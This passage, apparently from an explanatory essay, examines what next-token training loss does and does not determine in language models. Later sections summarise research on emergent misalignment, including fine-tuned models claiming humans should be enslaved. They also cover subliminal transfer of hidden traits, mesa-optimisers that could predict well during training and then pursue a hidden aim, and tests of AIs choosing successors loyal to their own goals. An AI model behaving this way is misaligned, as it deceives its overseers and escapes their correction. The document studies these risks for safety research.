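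The loss rewards this habit whenever the model is unsure of its decoding. Suppose its decoding favours the right sentence over a familiar saying by 50 to 1, but the saying is 1,000 times as common in text. The combined odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the saying, or about 95%. Weighing the evidence this way gives the lowest expected loss on ordinary text, where a sentence's frequency is a good guide to how likely it is. The researchers had chosen messages for which frequency was a bad guide.

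A perfect decoder would not make this error, because it would be certain of the right sentence however familiar the alternative was. The objective makes the model favor likely text, and this leads to errors when the model decodes poorly. If the model works through the letters one by one and the evidence improves to a million to one, the right sentence becomes 1,000 times as likely as the wrong one. Written reasoning should therefore help. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy's team found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did much better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the answer was likely text.

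Frequency affects factual answers in a similar way. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training text that describes Brand A's shoes as red 1,000 times for each time it describes Brand B's as blue. A model that ignores the brand and always gives "red" a probability of 1,000 in 1,001 has an average loss of only 0.008 nats on the colour. Learning the difference between the brands can't lower the average by more than that, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn it.

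In models from 2025, ordinary next-token training still passes on the data's imbalance toward popular answers. Liu and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen3 8B on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. The model answered 16% of the questions correctly, but the right answer was among its most probable candidates for 37% of them. They then continued training with a second objective that lowered the probability of popular wrong answers relative to the right one. Accuracy rose to 49%, compared with 39% when they continued ordinary next-token training.

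### Learning a fact in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. They fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when they gave a model the description and asked for the name, the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

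This error comes from which weights the gradient changes. When the model predicts the film title, "Daphne Barrington" is in its context, so the update strengthens the link from the name to the film. When it predicts "Daphne" at the start of the sentence, the causal mask hides the film title, so no update strengthens the link from the film to the name.

We can make this more precise with a single weight matrix W. Let h_A and h_B be the hidden states that A and B produce as inputs, and let u_A and u_B be the lists that turn the matrix's output into their logits. The logit for B after A is u_B · W h_A. Training on "A is B" adds a small multiple of the outer product u_B h_Aᵀ to W, which changes the two logits in proportion to

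B after A: (u_B · u_B)(h_A · h_A)

A after B: (u_A · u_B)(h_B · h_A)

If each list, treated as a vector, has length one, the first product is 1. The second depends on how similar A and B are. For two unrelated lists of 6,144 numbers, each bracket is typically around 0.013, so the reverse link changes about 1/6,000 as much as the forward link, and it is as likely to weaken as to strengthen. A real transformer has many layers, but the same asymmetry applies to any association stored this way.

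The loss doesn't reward a model for lacking the reverse direction. If other texts mention the film before its director, they train that direction, and a model with the lowest possible loss on all text would need both directions. But many facts appear only a few times, often in the same order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem therefore remains even after training on trillions of tokens, because under Zipf's law there are always more rare facts.

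One remedy is to train on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and titles intact. "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" also appears as "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington", which trains the model to predict the name from the film title. With the same amount of computation, models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models. With the same data, which meant twice as much training, they also did better on standard tests.

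Changing the prediction task helps too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. A fine-tuning method that let Llama use text on both sides of a gap raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

The problem concerns facts stored in the parameters. If the sentence about Barrington is in the prompt, the model can easily use attention to find the name from the film, so a current model with a search tool can often avoid the problem. But the large open models of 2026 still learn mainly by predicting text from left to right, so a fact that appeared in their training data in only one order should still be harder for them to recall in the other.

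### Copying the training text

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text word for word, which is the best possible prediction on that text. Suppose a passage of 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 2 nats per token. A model that memorises it can reduce its total loss from 2,000 nats to nearly zero. Storing the passage would take about 2,900 bits and would reduce the loss every time the passage recurs. The benefit is negligible for a passage that appears once in trillions of tokens, but memorising is a good use of parameters for a licence agreement or a famous speech that appears thousands of times.

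A model can fit its training data by memorising answers or by learning a rule. The answer to a sum of two numbers below 100 contains about 7 bits of information. If a general method for addition takes up 5,000 bits of a model's capacity, memorising uses less capacity for up to about 700 different sums, and the method uses less beyond that. The training loss doesn't measure how much capacity is used, so it favours the method only once there are too many sums to memorise.

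In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model can memorise by training models on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorisation. The amount memorised grew with the dataset and then levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. They also trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of increasing size. These models memorised until they reached capacity, then memorised individual examples less and began to generalise.

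Other estimates of capacity are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' approach on its own small transformers and obtained about 0.8. All these estimates imply that a large model can't store most of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest K2-Horizon model could hold about 1.4 trillion bits. Its 15.1 trillion training tokens correspond to roughly 63 trillion bytes of text. Even compressed to 0.6 bits per byte, the rate Greene measured for a good compressor, that text would take up 38 trillion bits, nearly 30 times the model's capacity.

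How much a model copies from its training data depends on its size and on how often passages recur, as well as on the loss. Developers remove duplicates partly to reduce this copying. Miao and Kearns question whether they should remove them everywhere, since doing so also increases the share of facts that appear only once, which the birthday bound links to more invention.

Limited capacity can also cause invention directly. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that must judge whether statements are true. It has seen every true statement, and the true ones are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements. If the model is to accept all the true statements and only a fraction ε of the false ones, it needs about

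log₂(1/ε) bits per fact

Accepting only 1% of falsehoods takes 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting only one in a million takes 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of accepted falsehoods, but no finite number of bits eliminates them all.

Guo and Li prove that a model short of memory gets the lowest logarithmic loss by giving every true statement high confidence, most false ones none, and the remaining false ones exactly the same confidence as the true ones. Its loss would be higher if it became unsure of everything, or if it forgot some facts and remembered others. Small transformers trained on random strings behaved much like this optimal model, as did larger pretrained models fine-tuned on book identification numbers.

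The proof concerns yes-or-no judgements, so it doesn't directly give a hallucination rate for a model that writes text. But it offers an explanation for invented references, which the birthday bound doesn't explain. A model may have seen a real article many times and still have too little memory to distinguish it from every plausible article that nobody wrote. More parameters would help, but general knowledge of language competes for the same space and lowers the loss more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Some open models now have more parameters than that, but they must also store much else. Looking facts up in a database avoids the limit because the model doesn't have to store them in its parameters.

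## What does the loss leave undecided?

Two models with different parameters can make the same predictions on ordinary text, and so have the same loss. In the hand-worked network from the section on backpropagation, the logit for "tea" is the product of two weights, 0.5 and 1. Weights of 0.1 and 5 have the same product, so they also give "tea" a probability of 62.2%. But the two versions respond differently to further training. After one update with a step size of 0.1 on a text that continues with "tea", the probability rises to 63.4% in the first version and 80.9% in the second.

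The loss also doesn't constrain the network's predictions in situations that never occur in training. Suppose the network has a third weight, which multiplies an input that is always 0 in the training text. The slope for this weight is always 0, so without weight decay it keeps its random starting value. If the input is ever 1, that random value affects the prediction.

The loss and the data therefore do not fully determine which solution training reaches. That also depends on the starting parameters, the architecture and the optimiser. A training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss is called its implicit bias.

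### Which solution gradient descent reaches

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, worked out this bias for a simplified language model. Only the output layer learns, and each context has a fixed hidden state with more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. Infinitely many settings of the output layer can then bring the training loss arbitrarily close to its minimum.

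To approach the minimum loss, a model must meet two conditions. First, for any two tokens that do follow a context, the difference between their logits must match the log of the ratio of their observed frequencies. If "tea" follows 50% of the time and "coffee" 30%, the logit for "tea" must be higher by ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51. Second, tokens that never follow the context, such as "gravel", should have a probability of zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so the gap between their logits and those of the tokens that do occur must keep growing. The parameters can grow in many different directions to widen this gap.

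Suppose the hidden state for the drinks context is (2, 1), and let w be the output-layer row for "tea" minus the row for "gravel". The gap between their logits is w · (2, 1). Three choices of w give the same gap there but disagree about an unfamiliar context whose hidden state is (0, 3):

| w | Length of w | Gap in the familiar context | Gap in the unfamiliar context |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.6 |
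| (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1 | −3 |

Multiplying any of these choices by larger and larger numbers pushes the probability of "gravel" in the familiar context towards zero. In the unfamiliar context, the first choice favours "tea", the second favours neither word, and the third favours "gravel".

Thrampoulidis proves that under gradient descent the weights end up growing in the direction of the shortest solution that gives every token that occurred a score at least 1 higher than every token that didn't, even though the loss doesn't penalize length. Here that is the first row of the table. With one context, the reason is that every update adds a multiple of the hidden state (2, 1) to w, so w grows in that direction wherever it started.

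The theorem assumes plain gradient descent that runs forever. It also doesn't cover real transformers, which learn their hidden states and are trained on far more contexts than a hidden state has dimensions. It shows that training can favour one of many equally good solutions, but not which one a large model will reach.

### Equal loss, unequal results

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, provided early experimental evidence that the choice of solution matters. Their models filled in a hidden word using the words on both sides, so this was not next-token prediction. The text came from an artificial grammar, which let the researchers calculate the true probabilities and the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then tested how well a linear classifier could read parts of each sentence's grammatical structure from the hidden states:

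| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an objective meant to spoil later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The classifier in the last row worked directly from the correct probabilities. Those probabilities have a perfect loss but gave the worst results, so ordinary training must put more useful information into the hidden states than the predictions contain. In other runs, accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off.

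Architecture can have a similar effect. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, compared two standard transformers with 3 billion parameters each. The wider model, with 128 layers, had a lower training loss than the deeper one, with 512. But their average test scores were almost the same, and the deeper model did better on school mathematics.

A model with a higher loss can even do better after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model several times, changing only how strongly weight decay shrank the parameters. The held-out loss was 2.6088 at the usual strength of 0.1, 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0, so perplexity was about 1% higher at 0.3 and 10% higher at 1.0. After fine-tuning on six datasets of written reasoning, both models with a higher loss did noticeably better than the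 one trained at 0.1, and the one trained at 0.3 did best.

Han and colleagues found the same benefit from stronger weight decay in other models of up to 4 billion parameters, although lower loss still usually went with better results. They offer three possible explanations. Stronger weight decay made topics and sentiment easier to read from the hidden states with a linear classifier. It reduced the number of independent directions in the matrices that compare queries and keys, by about half at a strength of 1.0. It also narrowed the gap between training loss and held-out loss, a sign of less overfitting. The researchers caution that for very large models with long training runs, lower loss may matter more than easier fine-tuning.

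Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *NITP* that next-token loss constrains a final hidden state mainly in the directions that separate the likely tokens, and that changes in other directions hardly affect the loss. To constrain hidden states more directly, they added a second loss that trains each final hidden state to predict the next token's hidden state in an early layer. This raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 5.7 percentage points, with about 2% more computation. They attribute the gain to hidden states that spread over more directions. But a wider spread isn't always a sign of a better model, since Li, Agrawal and colleagues' Pythia models improved at trivia while their hidden states were concentrating in fewer directions.

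### Facts stored as a map

A model can also store the same facts in different ways. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) returned to the path-finding task on which next-token training had failed. They had models memorise one fixed graph, whereas each prompt in the original task listed the edges of a new graph. They trained the models both to name a neighbour of a given node and to produce the path from the centre to a given end node, and held out some paths for testing.

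This time the models succeeded. On some graphs they correctly predicted the first step of every held-out path, even when their training on paths included only that difficult first step. They did well on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes.

The result is hard to explain if a model stores facts in a lookup table. Take the path 7→5→1→8. Each node would have an unrelated random embedding, and a weight matrix W would add up one outer product for each edge. Writing e for an embedding, the logit for node v after node u would be

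e_u · W e_v

This is high for 5 and 1, and for 1 and 8, but gives no information about 5 and 8. To get from 8 to the first step, the model would have to chain several lookups, and it had no training on the intermediate steps.

The models had instead arranged the embeddings like a map. In the simplest version, the logit is just

e_u · e_v

Training on the edge between 5 and 1 pulls their embeddings together, and training on the edge between 1 and 8 does the same for 1 and 8. The embeddings of 5 and 8 therefore end up close, although no edge joins them. To find the first step towards 8, the model only has to choose the neighbour of 7 whose embedding is closest to that of 8.

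Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several explanations for why models learn the map instead of the table. Practice at finding paths isn't necessary, because the map also formed in models that trained only on edges. The models also have enough capacity for a table, since the same architectures memorised the edges with one when the researchers froze the embeddings in small models. The table formed faster, in as few as two updates on small graphs compared with about 100 for the map. And the map isn't much more compact, since the table needs at most twice as much storage for graphs like these.

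There is a partial explanation of the map for a model too simple to store a table. Its embeddings settled into the few directions that describe the graph's broadest structure, even though there were more dimensions than nodes and no penalty on large parameters. It is still unknown why a larger model learns the map when it could use a table. The evidence also comes from artificial graphs, and the largest ones required training on each edge in both directions to avoid the reversal curse.

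### From bad code to bad behaviour

The choice between solutions can affect how a model treats people. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and some claimed that humans should be enslaved. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found this effect, called emergent misalignment, highly unexpected.

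The training examples fit at least two rules: write insecure code, or cause harm in general. A model that followed either rule would predict the insecure code well. This explains why a model could learn the broader rule, but not why training so often leads to it.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, judging by efficiency and stability. Broadly, a solution is efficient if a small change in parameters lowers the loss a lot, and stable if its loss stays low when the parameters are disturbed.

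Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No run with a similar or lower loss behaved meaningfully better on other subjects. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the bad examples, the worse it behaved on other subjects. A narrow solution could still exist, since changing the schedule is only one way to look for it.

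The general solution may be less general than it seemed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's hidden states before fine-tuning to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would for single prompts. Still, they could predict much of the pattern before fine-tuning.

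Changing the format of the training examples while keeping their content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Fine-tuning on medical advice and on financial advice shifted one model's hidden states in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was only −0.04, whereas a single switch from good to bad would have produced similar directions in both cases.

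In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from a surface feature, a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

### How numbers can pass on a preference

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove everything except the numbers and fine-tune a student model on the lists. The student becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

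Teacher and student normally have to start from the same parameters. A simple argument shows why, if the teacher acquired its trait through training. Suppose that training moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ, and let J be the table of slopes that says how each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

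step = η JᵀJΔ

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · step = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. If Δ was a gradient step on some task, the student's step also lowers the loss on that task or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a teacher and a student model each have two parameters, a and b, which start at 0. In both models, the preference for cats is a + 3b and the tendency to write a certain number is 2a + b. One training step that favours cats, with a step size of 0.1, moves the teacher to a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, which raises its tendency to write the number to 0.5. The student then takes one step towards matching that 0.5, with the same step size, and moves to a = 0.1 and b = 0.05. Its preference for cats is now 0.25, although it trained only on the number.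 In a model with a different starting point, the same parameters may affect the outputs differently. If the student's preference for cats were a − 3b, the same step would lower it to −0.05.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument for networks that classify handwritten digits. The teacher learns to recognise digits but also has extra outputs that receive no training. The student learns only to copy these extra outputs on random noise, yet it recognises digits much better than chance. The paper's analysis predicts that the student acquires more of the teacher's skill when there are more extra outputs, and the experimental results match this prediction.

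The guarantee covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a teacher that has moved further from the starting point gives a clearer signal at first, but a student that takes many steps may recover a smaller share of what the teacher learned. The argument also doesn't directly cover the cat experiment, where the teacher's preference comes from an instruction rather than a change in its parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher turns its preference into numbers in an essentially random way, and that only a model with the same structure can trace the numbers back to the preference. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect.

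In language models, the effect is fragile. Most experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and adds a matrix made from two much smaller ones. The matrix's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. For one Qwen model, Nief and colleagues found that fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves raised the rate of "wolf" answers from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32. At rank 512 the rate was only 10.3%, and the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. At rank 32, removing the standard opening instruction that had been present during fine-tuning nearly eliminated the effect, lowering the rate to 12.9%. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because the digit networks don't use it.

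The optimiser also matters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Adam reliably passed on the teacher's preference and plain stochastic gradient descent didn't, though both reached a similarly low loss. The loss therefore left this trait undecided. The result is awkward for the argument above, which is about plain gradient descent. One possible explanation is that the argument guarantees the direction of the first step but not its size. The same paper found only a weak signal for the preference in the gradient, and Adam enlarges small but consistent slopes.

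### Simplicity, flatness and small parameters

Researchers often explain implicit bias as a tendency of training to reach flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for stochastic gradient descent. Because text is unpredictable, even a model with the true probabilities gets a non-zero gradient from almost every batch, so its parameters keep moving. They move most in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Over many small updates, this movement carries the model along the set of equally good solutions towards flatter ones.

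Their experiments fit the theory. The total curvature of the loss was 19.3 around the deliberately spoiled model and 8.0 around the ordinary one. They also studied a simplified bracket language, in which a model can fill in one missing bracket perfectly either by counting brackets or by combining many random features. They proved that the flattest solution is to count brackets, and that this solution also works on sequences where the brackets don't balance.

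But flatness depends on the parameters as well as on what the model computes. Suppose "tea" really does come next 62.2% of the time in the two-weight network. Every pair of weights with a product of 0.5 then has the lowest possible loss, and the total curvature is

0.622 × 0.378 × (first weight² + second weight²)

This is 0.29 for weights of 0.5 and 1, and 5.9 for weights of 0.1 and 5. Both versions make the same prediction for every input, so they handle unfamiliar text identically despite their difference in flatness. Flatness does affect how they respond to an update. The formula also shows that the flattest pair has the smallest sum of squares, so in this network a preference for flatness favors the same weights as a preference for small parameters.

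The explanation based on small parameters has the most support in Thrampoulidis's linear model, where gradient descent provably finds the shortest direction. Han and colleagues' results are less direct evidence, because stronger weight decay changed the loss and the hidden states as well as the size of the parameters. Small parameters don't explain the map in the graph experiments, because the map formed without weight decay and the table's parameters need not be much larger than the map's.

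Simplicity doesn't explain the map well either, because the map is about as complex as the table and takes longer to find. It is a more plausible explanation for emergent misalignment, because "cause harm" is a simpler rule than "cause harm only in code". But a model that had learned only the simpler rule should behave much the same whether its training examples looked like advice or code. Noroozizadeh and colleagues list flatness and other measures of complexity among the explanations for the map that still need testing.

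## Does the objective give the model a goal or a character?

Training selects parameters that give a low loss, but the resulting model need not have low loss as a goal. In the hand-worked network, for example, an update made "tea" more probable, but the network still only multiplied its input by two weights. Nothing in it represents the loss or compares one outcome with another. The loss is computed only during training, not when a model later generates text.

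People often compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. We inherited desires that helped them reproduce, such as those for food and companionship, but most people don't try to have as many children as possible, and many use contraception. Selection can therefore produce goals that differ from the standard it selects by. Researchers disagree about whether next-token prediction produces any goals, and whether such goals would belong to the network or to the characters in the text it writes.

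### One model, many characters

According to the simulator view, a base model has no single aim but can write as characters with almost any aim. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) credits this idea to several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous blogger janus. Similarly, the laws of physics govern a person running for a bus without sharing that person's goal. In one story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, the network needs some representation of what David wants, but it doesn't need to want the job itself.

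*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A model that infers these from the first page of a document predicts the second page better, so the loss rewards inferring them, just as it rewards inferring the bias of a coin from earlier flips. But the next document may come from someone with opposite values, so no single persona gives a low loss on all the text.

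In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as systems that play a role, much as an actor does. If a chatbot says that it fears being switched off, it may say so because the line fits the role, since many fictional AIs say such things. The comparison with an actor has limits, though. In a game of twenty questions, a human player picks an object and sticks to it, but a model may not have picked one. If the software generates the model's last answer again, the model can name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

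### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objects to describing these models as imitators or simulators. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose each line of a web page gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves, smaller one first, as in "8,633, 89, 97". The page's author only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model that has read "8,633" must factor it to predict "89". Its loss on that number is 3.2 nats if it guesses evenly among the 25 primes below 100, and close to zero if it can factor.

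The same applies to a scientific paper whose results nobody could have foreseen, and to human mistakes. A model can predict exactly which mistakes a writer will make without being prone to them itself. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if a system trained on such a task ended up thinking like a human.

Readers of the essay largely accepted that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. Some objected that this describes the training task and doesn't establish what kind of system training produces. That objection seems right, and it applies equally to inferring from the loss that the model must be a simulator. A model could write David's lines by running something like David's reasoning, or by working out from the outside what such a man would do. The coin example is a simple case of the second approach, because the predictor has to update a belief and a coin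 doesn't.

A practical consequence of Yudkowsky's argument is that a character's ignorance is weak evidence about what the model can do, because a capable model will write badly when predicting a poor student's homework.

### Could training produce an aim of its own?

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that training might produce a network that searches among options for the one that best serves some internal aim. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its aim might differ from minimising the loss. It could still predict well throughout training because doing so served its aim, then behave differently after training ended.

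Some internal search would help with prediction. For example, looking for strong moves helps a model predict a chess champion's next move. But the model would look for strong moves for White on White's turn and for Black on Black's turn, so this search doesn't amount to a lasting goal of the network's own.

The main argument against a lasting aim is that pretraining doesn't reward a model for pursuing one. Suppose a network favoured tea, and so gave "tea" more than its true probability. That would raise the average loss without changing the text that follows, because teacher forcing feeds the model the training text whatever it predicts. Training does reward a model for preparing hidden states that help with later predictions, but its predictions can't make the later text easier to predict.

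This argument does not rule out an aim that never changed a prediction during training, because such an aim would leave the loss unchanged. The aim is less likely, though, because it would take up capacity that could otherwise lower the loss. The argument also covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model's own outputs determine the reward. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go from reinforcement learning alone. Those networks had never read about any characters, so their goal-directed play must have come from the training itself.

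### The assistant as a selected character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic apply the simulator view to chatbots. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mainly interact with. To predict how training on a new example will change the Assistant, they suggest asking what sort of character would respond as the example does.

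Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to use archaic bird names also led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how this could happen. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.1% that the Assistant is a nineteenth-century speaker. Such a speaker uses an archaic name 90% of the time and a modern one 1% of the time. After one archaic name, the probability of the nineteenth century becomes

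(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 8%

After a second example, the probability that the speaker is from the earlier century is 89%. The Assistant's answers then become more likely to reflect everything else the model has learned about that century. If the user had asked for archaic names, speakers from either century would have used them, so the examples would not have been evidence about the speaker. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment the same way, along with the finding that it disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

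Post-trained models also make mistakes that suggest their behavior has a human source. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Studies of models' internals also suggest this. One study found a direction in the hidden states that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Another study estimated that under 1% of the features it examined were specific to the post-trained model.

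Marks and colleagues acknowledge that current tools may be better at finding features that come from pretraining than new ones. They also attribute unhuman errors, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the model simulating the Assistant imperfectly. That is plausible, but if every unhuman behaviour can count as a failed simulation, such behaviour can't be evidence against the theory.

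Before this account appeared, nostalgebraist (2025) had argued in *the void* that the Assistant began as a badly underspecified character. Developers had models continue the words of a helpful AI when no such AI existed and almost no text described one. Models had to infer the rest from hints, and later models were trained on text about the earlier ones. Hubinger commented that he agreed with essentially all of the essay, except the idea that talking about future alignment problems has a substantial effect on models. In a later post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports an impression that assistants have become more capable but less coherent as characters. If that is right, more post-training doesn't simply produce a more clearly defined version of one character.

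### Is there anything behind the character?

Supporters of persona selection can still disagree about how much it explains, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. People often draw this as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

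To look for preferences outside the Assistant's own lines, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that asked for one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off at "it came up", and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, while the base model usually gave each side about 50%.

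A pure predictor of ordinary text should have no reason to favour either side, so post-training changed more than what the Assistant says. The result could mean that the network has taken on the Assistant's preferences, that it now predicts stories in which things go well for the Assistant, or that the Assistant's traits have spread to every speaker. But when Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because the model usually shows no consistent goals outside chats.

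### Changing what models read about AI

If models learn the Assistant character from their training text, changing that text should change the character, even with the same loss function. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on ordinary web text, some on text with most discussion of AI removed, and others on text with added synthetic documents in which AIs behaved well or badly. When added throughout training, these documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

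The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it scenarios with two options, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option on 2,671 questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents:

| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
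| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Good AIs, added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good AIs, added in mid-training only | 6% | 24% |
| Good AIs, added in a final billion tokens | 1% | 15% |
| Bad AIs, added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad AIs, added in mid-training only | 67% | 45% |
| Bad AIs, added in a final billion tokens | 74% | 46% |

The base-model results follow almost directly from the loss. A model trained to match text will predict that an AI behaves well if most of the relevant text describes AIs that way. Documents about good AIs also lowered the base model's rate from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions that the researchers had not used to write documents.

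The results after post-training are more informative about the Assistant. All the models were fine-tuned on the same set of about two million conversations, then trained on preferred and rejected answers. The benefit of reading about good AIs shrank but persisted. However, the model that had read about bad AIs throughout ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, so models don't simply become what they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

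The effect may also be narrower than a change of character. Documents about good AIs made little difference to scores on a Big Five personality test. Fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a kind AI companion, did much worse than the synthetic documents. The synthetic documents described the same kinds of high-stakes choices the models were tested on, which may explain some of their advantage. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition and did not use reinforcement learning.

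### Does the effect last?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, about either good or bad AIs, and then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about mathematics and code. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the two versions still differed in the expected direction, but by less. On most tests of chat behaviour, they had similar results. In tests where the model acted as an agent, neither version differed significantly from a model trained on no extra documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about bad AIs did better.

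The two studies used different models, amounts of text and later training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that a few hundred million tokens of stories and articles about AI will determine how an assistant behaves in realistic work.

Minder and colleagues made a more thorough change by adding short first-person comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents, each responding to the document in the voice of a character with a fixed set of values. They compared a model trained on these comments throughout pretraining with one trained on them only at the end. Both models trained on the same tokens in different orders, and then on the same 300,000 conversations in the character's voice.

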